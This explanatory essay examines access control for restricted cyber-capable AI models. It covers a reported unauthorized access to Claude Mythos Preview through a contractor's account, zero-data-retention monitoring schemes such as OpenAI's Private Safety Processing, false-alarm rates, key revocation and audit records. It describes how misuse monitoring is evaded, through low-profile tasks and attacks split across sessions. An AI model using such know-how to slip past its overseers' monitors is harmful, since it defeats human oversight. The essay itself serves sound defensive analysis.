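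### The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, to about 40 companies so they could improve their security before a wider release. A small group of outsiders gained access to it on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it.

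The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by using that person's access and information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

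Other accounts differ on how the group got past the login. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown blames a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials. In Underhill's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (2026), a commentator says that changing a model name was reportedly enough. Anthropic has not confirmed either version.

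Guessing a restricted model's address shouldn't be enough to gain access to it. Either the server did not check whether the contractor's account was approved for Mythos, or the account was approved and unapproved people used it. The first problem requires a check on every request, and the second requires individual logins and tighter control over contractors.

None of this required a jailbreak, so the incident provides little evidence of how well Mythos's guardrails resist jailbreaks. Storing the restricted capability in an adapter or module wouldn't have helped if the same account could switch it on.

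Monitoring for dangerous requests would also have found little. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group stuck to simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Comparing the people who used the model with the approved list would have been more likely to expose the group, if the logs identified individuals.

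David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That argument is sound, and it supports limits such as Anthropic's later cap of 75 people for Red Team Access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the incident doesn't establish that.

### What zero data retention removes

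Monitoring requests conflicts with keeping them confidential. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. The hospital may not want such a log to contain its patients' records or a list of flaws it hasn't fixed.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of these logs. It still checks each request as it arrives and collects account and usage data. Some API features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, keep their content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

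An attack spread over several conversations is harder to see without the logs. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks separately about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Anthropic decided it needed the logs, so it required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. It expected the rule to be unpopular. By September it had announced an alternative, which Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* as a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

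### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's answer to the same problem is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and now generally requires for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests.
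3. If it finds a risk, it sends OpenAI the category and severity, but none of the content.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate. It may choose to share the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal against a suspension.

In another version, OpenAI stores the content encrypted. In its August preview, it said that the customer would control the keys and its staff would have no copy. The monitoring software still has to read the content, so confidentiality depends on that software as well as the encryption.

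OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

The short signal makes it hard for OpenAI to tell misuse from false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions involve misuse, and the software flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones, so only 9 / 109 ≈ 8% of the alerts would be correct. A person who read the flagged sessions could clear many of the harmless ones, but OpenAI sees only a category and a severity.

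Penetration testing makes this harder, because an authorised tester asks about weaknesses, remote access and detection in ordinary work. The evidence of permission is in the contract with the hospital, and only the firm can supply it. Someone outside the testing team should receive the alerts, because otherwise a tester who misuses the model could be the one who decides whether to report it.

OpenAI's announcement reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or outside audit. An independent evaluator could spread a harmless simulated attack over ten sessions and check that it triggers an alert and that no content leaves the customer's storage. The evaluator should also delete some of the stored records to test whether the system detects the gap or records it as inactivity.

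### Withdrawing access

The simplest way to withdraw access is to let it expire. The firm's approval for the hospital could end on the last day of the contract, and the firm would have to ask for an extension to keep access after that. Without an end date, someone has to remember to turn it off. Models can also have end dates. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

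A developer can also suspend access when a user stops meeting the conditions. If an individual Daybreak user turns off the required account security, OpenAI can withdraw the special access without affecting their ordinary ChatGPT account. To regain access, the user has to verify their identity again and reapply, even after turning security back on.

Regularly replacing a key limits how long a stolen copy works. In August, OpenAI told customers to create a new project key or refresh the old one after changing certain Daybreak settings. For a planned change, the firm can create the new key, switch its programs to it, delete the old key and confirm that it no longer works. After a suspected theft, the firm should delete the old key immediately, even though this will interrupt the programs that use it.

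Blocking new requests may not stop work in progress. AISI's cyber tests of Astra ran for many hours, and a thief could use a stolen account to start a task just before the firm discovers the theft. The developer therefore needs a way to stop tasks that are already running. Old projects also need checking, because OpenAI warns that some organisation-wide access may continue while a customer moves to the newer project settings.

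All these methods work because the developer's server has to approve the next request. Someone who has both the base model and a released adapter or weight-rearranging key can use them without that approval, so the developer can't recall the adapter or key. The developer can only stop sending updates, sue the customer or release a new base model that the old file doesn't work with.

### What an auditor needs to see

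Suppose that the hospital finds that someone broke into a neighbouring clinic through its network during the test. An auditor would have to establish whether the firm's access made this possible, and would need these records:

- the approval, with its expiry date, the permitted models and the conditions that the firm accepted;
- the contract that lists the systems and dates the hospital authorised;
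- a history of changes to roles, project settings, keys and the allowlist, with the name of whoever made each change;
- for each request, the time and time zone, request ID, person or program, organisation, project, network address, tool and access setting;
- the model that the program asked for, the exact model that answered, and any adapter that the server attached;
- every block, alert and switch to a fallback model, with the reason and any later decision by a person;
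- the actions that the model took through its tools, and who reviewed its findings;
- the time of each withdrawal, and a test showing that the old login or key stopped working.

The auditor has to reconstruct the settings as they were when the request arrived, because someone may have changed them since the attack. The logs should identify keys by a label, because a log containing the keys themselves would be a target for theft.

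With zero data retention, OpenAI can't supply the prompts and answers, so the auditor has to get them from the firm. The hospital's contract should require the firm to keep these records for a fixed period and hand them over after an incident.
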